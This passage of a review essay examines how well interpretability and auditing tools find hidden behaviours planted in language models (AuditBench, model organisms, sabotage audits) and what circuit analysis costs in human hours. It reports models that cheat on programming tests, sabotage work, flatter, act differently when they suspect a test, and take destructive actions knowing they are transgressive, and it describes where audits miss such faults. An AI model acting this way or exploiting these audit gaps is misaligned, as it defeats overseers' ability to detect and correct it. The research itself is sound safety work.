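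| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, in batches | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, in batches | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the agent has begun, in batches | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

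The three best tools are all black-box methods, although they need more control over the input than an ordinary chat window gives. The five white-box tools were two kinds of steering, SAEs, the logit lens, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training, the rate stayed at about 34%. With the stronger training, white-box tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat alone. Activation oracles and one kind of steering were the most useful of the five, while SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

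Black-box tools also had limits. Most of the best one's lead came from the models trained on documents, where it succeeded more than 80% of the time, perhaps because continuing raw text resembles how those models were trained. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 did worse.

The tools did not have equal budgets. The 25,000-token limit covers what the agent writes but not what its tools return. When the agent makes one request to a batch tool, a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts, and the agent receives all the answers. The SAE, logit-lens and oracle tools return one fixed set of readings from 50 general prompts, so an agent that suspects something about AI laws can't ask for the features that are active on a question about them. The gap between 58.0% and the white-box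 scores is therefore better evidence about these particular tools than about black-box and white-box methods in general.

Much of the gain may come from the number and variety of prompts, since the same three tricks were no better than chat when the agent used them one prompt at a time. A natural control would be a tool that sends 100 ordinary questions at once, but none of the 13 configurations does this. Another would be an agent that makes its ten guesses without querying the model, because a list of ten common faults could easily include flattery. AuditBench also has no harmless models, and the agent works on the assumption that there is something to find, so the success rates don't show how often it would report a fault in a sound model.

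In one of the researchers' case studies, the agent discovered a model's scepticism about AI laws in one run out of 16 with chat alone, and in eight with SAE features. The features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias showed. But activation oracles succeeded in 14 runs on the same model, and two of the batch tools each succeeded in 15. The model was also one of 12 that the researchers had used to tune their tools, so it is a favourable example. In another case, a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped, but when the model had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed this up.

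### Good evidence that does not help the investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an agent. A language model tried to guess the behaviour from the tool's output alone, and a judge who knew the behaviour decided whether each piece of output was strong evidence of it. Some tools did well on these tests but did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

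Agents often fail to use a good tool well. One tool let them have the model continue raw text, one prompt at a time, but in two thirds of the runs they never used it. They found the planted behaviours in only about 15% of runs, although the batch version of the tool reveals those behaviours reliably. Another tool let them write the start of the model's answer, but they often chose words the model would probably have used anyway. The batch tools help partly because they take these choices away from the agent.

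A noisy tool can also draw an agent away from a search that would have worked. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from them, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself, which agents with chat alone almost never asked about. Steering towards honesty made models report faults they didn't have, which the agents then investigated. On the models that were easiest to audit, the summaries lowered the agent's success rate by 5 percentage points and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

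Finally, it is easier to recognise evidence for a known behaviour than to work out the behaviour from the evidence. For the model that cheated on programming problems, one SAE feature was described as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". Someone who already knows that the model cheats will see the connection, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code, and did not check whether the model wrote the expected results into its programs. The same problem arises with black-box tools. The Petri summaries for one model directly described how its enthusiasm grew during a conversation, and agents mistook this for flattery.

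A tool's score on its own is therefore a poor guide to its value in an investigation, much as the faithfulness scores of heat-maps did not predict whether they helped people. But the gap between score and value depends on the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues expect it may shrink as agents become more capable. A professional programmer might also have understood the SAE feature at once.

### The same behaviour, trained in differently

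A tool's score on planted behaviours is a reliable measure of its quality only if those behaviours resemble ones that arise by accident. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They used three harmless behaviours: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and mentioning submarines in any military context. They trained these into two small models, each with about a billion parameters, using seven methods, and made 61 models.

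Six of the methods train the behaviour into a finished model, using example conversations, documents, or pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Each kind of data is used with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh method is meant to be more realistic. OLMo, one of the small models, has public training data, so the researchers could alter part of the original data and repeat the stage of training that used it. The model then learns the behaviour along with everything else it learns at that stage.

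They also made 96 models by distillation, training a "student" model to imitate the answers of a "teacher" model that already has the behaviour. The student and teacher always came from different model families, because a student can pick up traits from a teacher in its own family through hidden signals in the data.

A model that mentions submarines in every answer is easier to catch than one that does so occasionally. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the training until models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often, usually within 6 percentage points of a reference model. They then applied activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and a variant of it that works better in early layers.

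With activation oracles, an investigator identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in the students. Among the students, the rate was lowest, at 5.6%, for those whose teachers had learned from pairs of answers. It was 10.8% for the models with the more realistic training. A developer who tested an activation oracle only on ordinary, directly trained model organisms could therefore report a success rate more than twice as high as one who tested it on students, even though both sets of models behave alike.

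Training the cake models again with the data in a different order barely changed the scores, so the scores are unlikely to be due to luck in training. But the ranking of the methods changed from one behaviour to another, and sometimes from one base model to the other. Adding unrelated data does not reliably make a behaviour harder to find, although earlier work had suggested that it does. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, the added data lowered the score in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

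Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary model organisms may be easy to interpret partly because their training texts are written in an unnatural style, which leaves a trace in the activations. A student model is trained only on its teacher's ordinary answers, so it doesn't inherit the trace. Most of the better results also depended on comparing the model with a version from before the behaviour was trained in, which may not exist for a company's newest model.

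These models were very small and their planted behaviours were trivial, and a larger model might store a serious fault differently. The students' low scores show that a good result on one kind of model organism does not carry over to another. However, the students may be harder without being more realistic, so it is unclear which kind a real fault would resemble.

The results also affect how to read AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that every model showed its behaviour more than the original Llama did, but they did not match the models for how strongly they showed it, so part of the difference between models trained on documents and those trained on conversations could come from how often they misbehave. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a stricter check on 13 AuditBench models, apparently the smaller versions based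 on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen did. Only seven passed. A tool may therefore fail to find a behaviour because the model organism rarely shows it.

### Damaged model organisms

Training in a behaviour can also damage the rest of the model. Some of Sheshadri and colleagues' models began adding an invented user reply to the end of their answers. A mistake in the training data had caused this, so the researchers corrected it, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that researchers should routinely check for such damage. A good model organism should show its behaviour only when triggered and keep the original model's abilities. On unrelated topics, its text and activations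 should not reveal the behaviour.

Wang and colleagues applied these checks to 80 of the Pando models, which had learned to answer only yes or no. The models' chat quality had dropped to 86% of the original model's. Their written reasoning scored 0.47 on a scale where 1 means that a judge cannot tell it from the original's. Wang and colleagues then used pairs of better and worse answers to teach the same rules to fresh copies of the original model, and these copies showed much less damage.

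The repair changed some of the results for interpretability tools. The logit lens tended to improve most at revealing the rule in models whose general knowledge and chat quality recovered most. The checks of knowledge and chat quality accounted for an extra quarter of the variation in that improvement. Damage to the models may therefore explain some of the logit lens's poor results on Pando. However, this correlation does not show that the logit lens became better than having only examples of the model's answers.

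On 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens again worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. This is some evidence against the idea that a realistic model organism must be hard to interpret, and making a benchmark more difficult doesn't by itself make it more realistic. Behaviours seem easier to read with the logit lens when a model stays close to the original, but the training that Szablewski and colleagues consider most realistic usually made them harder to find with activation oracles.

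The relationship was less regular in a third set of models, which Wang and colleagues built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Each model had a bias in answering medical questions, such as recommending low doses for Asian patients. The variant of the logit lens revealed more about this bias in models that kept more medical knowledge, but it revealed less about a bias concerning women in models with better chat quality. White-box tools helped an investigator find the race bias, whereas steering made the age bias harder to find. An investigator using only black-box methods was more likely to find a bias if the model mentioned it often in its written reasoning (rank correlation 0.79).

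Wang and colleagues also propose a simple repair, which is to average the weights of the trained model with those of the original:

new weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × trained weights

Setting *q* to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the behaviour. At *q* = 0.8, one of the medical models gave the biased answer as often as before, while its other abilities had moved back towards those of the original model. The bias became too weak only when *q* was 0.6 or lower.

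Given the study's results, researchers who find nothing with an SAE in a model organism have to rule out that the training damaged the model before they blame the SAE. They have to make the same check when the SAE succeeds, since damage can leave traces that a real fault would not. The evidence is correlational, however, and nobody has yet shown that repairing a model organism makes a tool work better or worse on it.

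### Audits without an answer key

Companies now audit their own models before release. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's procedure with planted behaviours. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and included two harmless models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations for each model. A researcher who does this job in real audits then read the reports and looked through the most suspicious conversations. Within two hours, the researcher had classified all five models correctly, a result that coin tosses would give about 3% of the time.

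The agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually recognised sabotage in individual conversations, but averaging over thousands of them hid the evidence. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so the result is a minimum standard for an audit. The result also supports reading conversations more than reading activations, because the decisive evidence was in what the models wrote and did.

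An audit that finds nothing is especially hard to interpret. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), one of the arguments that its models are unlikely to have severe, pervasive and unknown faults rests on its alignment assessment. The value of such an argument depends on how often the assessment would catch a fault that was there. If *p* is the chance of a fault beforehand and *d* the chance that the audit would detect it, the chance of a fault after a clean audit is

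*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

assuming that the audit never accuses a sound model. Suppose *p* is 10%. With a detection rate of 58%, like the best tool on AuditBench, a clean audit lowers the chance to 4.5%. With 22%, the average over all tools on the hardest AuditBench models, it falls only to 8%. Real audits are more thorough than one run of a small agent, but their detection rate is unknown, and estimates of it from model organisms depend on how realistic those are.

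Positive findings are easier to check when they concern behaviour. In one of Anthropic's examples, an investigator agent read a model's internals and guessed that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent then confirmed this by asking the model questions. That confirmation would be just as good if the guess had come from a very unreliable tool.

Recent system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, also contain claims about what goes on inside a model. In its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic states that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate it "is aware that these actions are transgressive" at the time. Asking the model would not settle whether it is aware. A useful control would record the same activations while the model takes the same action with permission.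 If the supposed sign of awareness also appeared then, it might reflect only the subject of the conversation, just as some tools on Pando responded to a car's brand whether or not the model used the brand. If the sign appeared only without permission, the next step would be to suppress it and see whether the model behaved differently.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a measurement from the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each conversation from the automated audit, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. The score was 6 or higher in 43% of conversations, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

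To know what 43% means, we need the error rates of the procedure. Suppose it flags 80% of the conversations where the model really acts on such a belief, and 20% of the others. The true share is then

(0.43 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) ≈ 38%

If it wrongly flags 35% of the others, the true share is only 18%. The rise from 36% to 43% could also come from a change in the error rates, because the tools may work differently on a new model. Researchers could estimate both rates using model organisms trained to recognise tests and others trained to ignore them.

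Even an accurate share would not show how much suspecting a test changes the model's behaviour. The main complaint in cheema's post is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this effect. Researchers could estimate it by subtracting a "this is a test" direction from the model's activations, as they did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They would also need to subtract random directions of the same size for comparison, since any large enough change to the activations may alter the model's behaviour.

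After a real incident, investigators know the behaviour and have to find its cause. Suppose a model attacks a real computer system during a security exercise, and its activations suggest that it believed the system was part of the exercise. The log of its actions would fit equally well with a model that knew the system was real and attacked it anyway. To distinguish the two explanations, investigators could replay the incident with unmistakable evidence that the system is real. If the model was mistaken, it should stop this time. But the model might also stop because it recognises the replay as a test, so investigators would have to check for that too.

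Later incidents can also show whether an audit was too optimistic. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

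## Where the human hours go, and why they grow with the model

Treutlein and colleagues' auditor classified five models within two hours, largely by reading what the models had written. Explaining how a model produces even one simple behaviour takes far longer. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues did this by hand in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) for Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 Small.

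### A manual analysis, step by step

The work starts with choosing a behaviour narrow enough to study, which takes expert judgement. Lieberum and colleagues studied only the last part of answering multiple-choice questions, where a model that knows the right answer has to find its letter. Small models can't do this. On MMLU, a test of about 16,000 questions on subjects from school biology to accounting, Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the same as guessing, although it reached 32% when the researchers scored it on the text of the answers instead.

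Next, the researchers build the inputs. Lieberum and colleagues used six subjects on which Chinchilla did particularly well and ended each prompt with "Answer: (". Without this ending, the model would have split its probability between several almost identical tokens for the same letter. Noticing such a problem takes experience, but the rest of this step is routine.

Locating the components is the most mechanical step. Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and an MLP, or 5,200 components in total. A single run is enough to calculate how much each one adds directly to the logit of the right letter. Over 128 prompts, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80% of the positive contributions. When Lieberum and colleagues copied the activations of all 45 from one question into another, the model mostly gave the letter that was right for the first question. Choosing the measure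 still takes some judgement. They compared the right letter's logit with the average for all four letters, which misses any component that makes the model answer with a letter at all.

Guessing what the components do depends almost entirely on the researcher. Lieberum and colleagues plotted where each attention head attends and sorted the heads into four groups. Some attend to the correct answer's letter, some to all four answer letters about equally, and some mostly to one fixed letter whatever the answer. The rest seem to amplify information already there. The boundaries between the groups were not sharp. Sometimes the right guess is one that few people would think of. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that learned to use a Fourier transform to add numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect.

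Researchers then have to design tests that could prove the guess wrong, and revise it if it fails. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the heads attending to the correct letter look for "the Nth item in a list". Consistent with this, changing the punctuation between the answers or deleting the introduction made little difference. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the part of the heads' computation that they had isolated recovered only a third to half of the loss. A test with numbers as labels was uninformative because Chinchilla did badly on it even without any intervention. They concluded that the heads combine a general signal for list position with something specific to the letters A to D. They found no satisfying explanation for why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects.

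Writing up the results also takes judgement. Lieberum and colleagues summarised the heads in a few lines of pseudocode and found that the names they chose were only roughly right. For example, "item number" suggests a quantity that works the same way for ABCD, random letters and 1234. A more accurate description would have been harder to read.

This work produced a partial explanation of the last steps of one behaviour. It did not cover how Chinchilla knows which answer is correct. Programs now do more of the searching for components, but according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), explaining what the components do still largely requires human analysis.

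### Reported hours and yields

Researchers seldom report how many hours this work takes. Lieberum and colleagues call it "very labor intensive", but their main text gives no figure. Nanda, one of the seven authors but not a main contributor, called the project a "many month manual slog" in a post with the same title as the paper. Some of the effort went into extensively redesigning the team's code for large models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes circuit analysis in general as requiring substantial time and several researchers, but it doesn't give hours either.

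The time spent rating features by hand is just as hard to estimate. In Anthropic's 2023 paper on dictionary learning, "Towards Monosemanticity", one researcher rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. Ratings reflected the researcher's confidence in an explanation, how well the activations and the effects on the output fitted it, and how specific it was. A neuron can look meaningful from its strongest examples alone, so the researcher rated weak, medium and strong activations separately. The typical neuron scored 0, meaning that the researcher could not even form a hypothesis, while the typical feature scored 12, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The researcher made 412 ratings of 162 features and neurons, although a single layer had yielded more than 4,000 features. "Towards Monosemanticity" attributes the small sample to the labour involved, but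 its main text doesn't give the time per rating.

The best figures are for attribution graphs. To make one, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025) first trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, built from sparse features like those of an SAE. For a given prompt, the graph shows which features are active and how strongly they influence one another and the next token. Around a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. A program then removes the least influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, while the share of behaviour explained falls by only 20%. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

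A person has to make sense of what remains. In the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three separate features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers merged them because all that matters for this prompt is that the word starts with D. They tried several ways to automate this grouping, but none was sufficient. They also found their own feature labels generally more reliable than automated ones.

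Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding a circuit takes "a few hours" of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If "a few hours" means three, and a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, each satisfying account takes about 12 hours. The true figure may be lower, since researchers can give up early on a hopeless graph. The quarter is a rough estimate based on the researchers' own satisfaction rather than on a test of the graphs. Lindsey and colleagues add that even their successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

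Taylor and colleagues counted 160 person-hours in their auditing game, but that total covers everything the auditors tried, so we can't tell how many of those hours went to interpretability.

### A simple cost model

These figures are too scattered to add up, but a simple formula shows which quantities matter:

hours = *N* × (1 − *r*) × (*e* + *k*) / 60

*N* is the number of units to explain, such as features. *r* is the share of those units for which an earlier explanation still holds. *e* is the number of minutes needed to explain a unit, and *k* is the number of minutes needed to check the explanation.

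If a model has a million features, no earlier work applies, and each feature takes five minutes in total, the formula gives about 83,000 hours, or 42 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. The largest set of features that Lindsey and colleagues used for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, had 30 million. At the same speed, those would take 2.5 million hours, or 1,250 working years. In 2024, Anthropic estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that studies models' internal mechanisms. Those 50 people would have needed 25 years to label all 30 million features. The field was growing quickly, but 500 people would still need two and a half years.

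Five minutes is probably too low, since it leaves little time to test a description as thoroughly as Huang and colleagues did. At an hour per feature, a million features would take 500 working years. The formula also leaves out the connections between features, and a complete list of labels would not explain how they work together.

### The argument that people cannot keep up

The argument that manual interpretability cannot scale has four premises:

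1. Useful assurance needs wide coverage of the model, because a fault could lie in any part that nobody has examined.
2. Each unit needs an expert's time.
3. The number of units multiplies with the size of the model.
4. Little of the work carries over from one prompt or model to another.

If all four are true, *N* is large and keeps growing, *e* + *k* stays high, and *r* stays close to zero, so the hours grow with every new model. Critics can answer that partial understanding is enough for some purposes, which would remove the need for wide coverage, or that AI systems can replace the experts. There is some evidence on whether units multiply and whether work carries over.

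### Do the units multiply?

The answer depends on the unit. Chinchilla has about 600 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small but only about 36 times as many attention heads (5,120 against 144). Published circuits also give a rough idea of how many components researchers have to explain for one task. All but the last row of this table come from six analyses that *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* compares:

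| Task | Model | Components | Groups with a shared role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acronyms | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Year ranges | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Mary and John | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Mary and John | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Colours of objects | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Which box holds which object | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |
| Letter of the right answer, last steps only | Chinchilla | 32 heads, 13 MLPs | 4 (heads only) |

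The table lists 18 heads in GPT-2 Small's Mary and John circuit, which matches Wang and colleagues' count of 26 minus their eight backup heads. The larger models' circuits have more components, but the tasks differ too, so we can't tell from the table how much of the increase is due to size. The number of roles hardly changes. Understanding one head in a group makes the others easier to understand, so the hours may grow more slowly than the number of components. But researchers pick tasks they expect to be able to explain, and harder behaviours may involve many more roles.

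The number of features is much larger, but it depends on the dictionary size researchers choose as well as on the model. In 2023, Anthropic applied dictionaries of different sizes to the same small model. In the dictionary with 512 features, one responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Three did in the dictionary with 4,096 features, and many more did in the one with 16,384. The researchers suggest that a small dictionary may usefully summarize a larger one. If so, an auditor could start with the small dictionary and examine the finer features only where something looked wrong.

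A summary leaves more of the model unexplained, though. The dictionary of about 4,000 features accounted for 79% of the layer's contribution, and one of 131,072 features accounted for 94.5%, as measured by recovered loss, which can make a poor reconstruction look good. Reducing the unexplained share from 21% to 5.5% therefore took 32 times as many features, so an auditor who needs wide coverage faces a much larger *N*.

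Ameisen and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 300,000 and 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and of up to 10 million for a smaller model with 18 layers. With the smaller model's largest dictionary, the substitute model's most likely next token matched the original's only half the time, on a test that left out the easiest tokens. This suggests that millions of features are not enough for a faithful copy, even of a fairly small model. The researchers chose these dictionary sizes, so they don't show how many features either model needs.

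The training method also affects how many units there are. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studied language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. For the same task performance, their circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models. If the hours fell in proportion, an analysis that takes 16 weeks would take one. But companies deploy ordinary models, and the paper reports only preliminary results on connecting a sparse model to an existing ordinary model to help explain it.

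Longer outputs add to the work even if the model stays the same size. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods for finding circuits explain the choice of one token, while complex behaviours develop over long stretches of text. At three hours per token, explaining every choice in a 500-token answer would take 1,500 hours. Many of the tokens would be too predictable to need an explanation, but a researcher has to decide which ones matter.

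The premise is therefore well supported for long and complex behaviours and plausible for features. For a simple task that models of every size can do, there is little evidence that the number of roles grows.

### What carries over from one prompt to the next

Once someone has worked out that a feature responds to Texas, researchers can reuse that label, and the next graph with that feature takes less time to read. But each graph describes only one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues found, for example, that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyming word before it starts to write a line of verse, but they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their features sometimes miss the planning. They suspect that the mechanisms in their case studies operate more widely, but say they cannot guarantee this.

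It is hard to map the connections between features once for all prompts, which might otherwise avoid this problem. Millions of features pass information through the same shared channel, so almost any two of them have some connection in the weights, even if they are never active together. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these connections a central issue in moving from single examples to the whole model. They studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid them.

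In the 18-layer model, for example, Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games. Many led to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear link to games. When they gave more weight to connections between features that are often active together, many more of the top connections made sense. But this correction also moved some extremely weak connections to the top of the list, so it may introduce a distortion of its own.

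Individual weights have a similar problem. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so an explanation for one task may not hold for another. But it also reports that, in models whose weights are mostly zero, a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained across all the training text. Unlike explanations of ordinary models, these don't have to be redone for each new prompt.

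### What carries over from one model to another

Some findings do recur across models. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the sum, another computes its last digit, and together they give 95. The researchers found the same structure in the 18-layer model and report broad agreement with studies of addition in other language models. Someone studying addition in a new model would therefore know what to look for.

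Individual features can also recur across models. For the 2023 work, Anthropic trained two small transformers on the same data with different random seeds and made a separate dictionary for each. A feature for Arabic script in one model had a close counterpart in the other, with a correlation of 0.91 between their activations over about 41 million tokens. A computer can search for such pairs, so it could suggest labels for a new model's features without anyone reading examples. But these two models shared a design and training data, and the researchers had picked Arabic script partly because it is easy to study. Correlations could be much lower between models with different designs and training data.

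Larger models may also make some of the work easier. When Anthropic asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, many of the same features were active in all three languages. The share of features common to several languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. If one feature represents smallness in all three languages, researchers only have to explain that feature, when they might otherwise have to explain a separate one for each language.

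Components are harder to transfer. The circuits researchers found for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M have different numbers of heads and groups. A head's number in one model doesn't identify the matching head in another, so someone has to locate and label the heads again. Familiar labels can also mislead. One head in Pythia-160M had been labelled a "previous-token head", like those in the circuit that completes repeated sequences. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* reports that on 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. Experiments on the Mary and John task did not consistently support the label either, though it may fit better on those sentences than on ordinary text.

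The tools usually need retraining for each new model. The interpretability company Goodfire trained its own dictionary of 589,824 features to repeat Anthropic's method on a 12-layer model in *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*. A new dictionary also comes without labels. Ready-made SAEs may save this work if a model is only a modified version of an earlier one, but they can miss whatever the modification added, which may be why they did so badly on the Pando models. An audit before release would also have to be much faster than Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku's mechanisms, which was published five months after the model's release in October 2024.

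Methods carry over from one model to another better than results do. Lieberum and colleagues used techniques from work on small models, and Nanda reports that nothing fundamental broke at Chinchilla's size, though the software was a "massive infra pain". Nanda took this as a reason to study small models, where researchers get answers from experiments much faster. Working on small models saves hours on developing methods, but Lieberum and colleagues leave open whether other models answer multiple-choice questions the way Chinchilla does.

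"Little carries over" is therefore too strong as a general claim. Ideas about how a model might do a task often transfer, and so may some labels, but someone has to confirm them in each new model. To estimate *r*, researchers could time one team analysing a task in one model, then time two more teams analysing the same task in another model, one with the first team's results and one without. The difference between the last two times would show how many hours the results saved.

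### Computing, finding and checking

Faster software does little to reduce the human hours. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that finds a circuit in an average of 16.3 seconds, compared with 49.1 seconds for one of the best existing methods. The two make about the same number of errors (3.2 and 3.0 wrong connections per circuit). The new method is three times as fast, but if a person then needs three hours to understand the circuit, the 33 seconds saved reduce the total time by only 0.3%. Most of the tests used small artificial models. On a model the size of Chinchilla, the saving in computing time could be much larger, but people would also have more to explain.

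Computing can still be expensive. Ameisen and colleagues describe a significant up-front cost for training their substitute model, which they can spread over every graph they later make with it. If training costs $100,000, the training cost per graph is $1,000 for 100 graphs and $10 for 10,000. The hours people spend on each graph fall only as far as they can reuse labels and get faster with practice.

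The division of hours between finding an explanation and checking it also matters. Checking can be quick if the explanation makes a clear prediction. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph suggests that it first identifies the state as Texas. If so, replacing the features for Texas with those for California should change the answer to "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues tried this, and the answer changed as predicted. An expert had to identify the two sets of features and predict the result, but a computer could run the experiment itself.

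Checking that an explanation leaves nothing out takes longer. The test with Texas and California confirms that the model uses the intermediate step, but Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model uses a shortcut to the answer alongside it. A researcher who stopped after the test could have missed the shortcut. For single neurons, Oikarinen's estimate of $2.20 per description covers only the checking.

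In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), evaluating a whole study took an average of 1.0 hour for replications of known results, such as the Mary and John circuit, 2.3 hours for work on open-ended questions, and 3.35 hours for human-written code repositories, which are larger and have more complex documentation. These are times per evaluation and may not be hours of an expert's attention. Even if they were, they would be short compared with the many months that Lieberum and colleagues spent on Chinchilla. This suggests that checking a finished analysis can take much less time than producing one.

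This difference limits how much human time automation can save. Suppose that, of the five minutes per feature, four go to writing the explanation and one to checking it. If a machine wrote every explanation without human help, the human time for a million features would fall from 83,000 hours to about 17,000. Checking the explanations would still take one person more than eight working years, or 250 working years for the 30 million features of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

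## Letting AI systems do the analysis, and checking their work

Language models already do part of this work, and the systems differ mainly in who chooses the experiments. In a fixed pipeline, researchers choose them once for all features, and a language model only reads the results. Bills and colleagues labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL this way. EleutherAI's pipeline for SAE features is similar, but it also lists the words that each feature makes more likely, which helps make the descriptions more precise. A one-pass system gives a model the results of several kinds of experiment on one component and asks what the component does. An agent designs its own experiments and uses each result to decide what to try next.

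An early agent was MAIA (2024), short for "multimodal automated interpretability agent". Haklay, Prakash and colleagues credit it in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* with showing that an AI system can refine its hypotheses through its own experiments, much as human researchers do. FIND (2023), a test set from some of the same researchers as MAIA, asks for descriptions of black-box functions. For example, a system might have to work out, by trying inputs, that a function doubles every number except negative ones. FIND does not focus on circuits, as Khan, Kohli and colleagues point out in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*

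Machine-written text costs very little, but agents make many calls, so the cost can add up. An agent that tried to improve the Pando investigator cost about $600 to run.

### An agent on six published circuits

Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six circuits that other researchers had already explained, including the Mary and John circuits in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. They told the agent which components belonged to each circuit, and it had to work out what those components did. It started with attention patterns and logit-lens readings for ten prompts. In each round it wrote three to five hypotheses and chose new experiments, such as copying a component's output from one prompt into another. To test whether one head responded only to giving, it wrote the prompt "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to". The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls over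 4.5 rounds per component. Claude then grouped the components by their descriptions.

The one-pass system used the same model and the same kinds of experiment, but it received all the results at once and could not request more. GPT-5 graded both systems by matching each of their descriptions to a published one.

Both systems did fairly well, and about equally so, though neither consistently matched the human analyses. Perhaps the standard experiments already provide most of the information needed to label a head. Haklay and colleagues suggest that the score also doesn't capture what the agent adds. It compares only conclusions, so it doesn't reflect whether a system tested its hypothesis on new prompts, which only the agent can do.

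### Why agreement with a published answer can mislead

The published answer may be wrong. One head in Pythia-160M is labelled a "previous-token head", but the label seems wrong because the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of ordinary texts. An agent that correctly rejects such a label still loses marks. In the task of tracking which box holds which object, both systems found several heads that did not consistently behave as the original paper describes.

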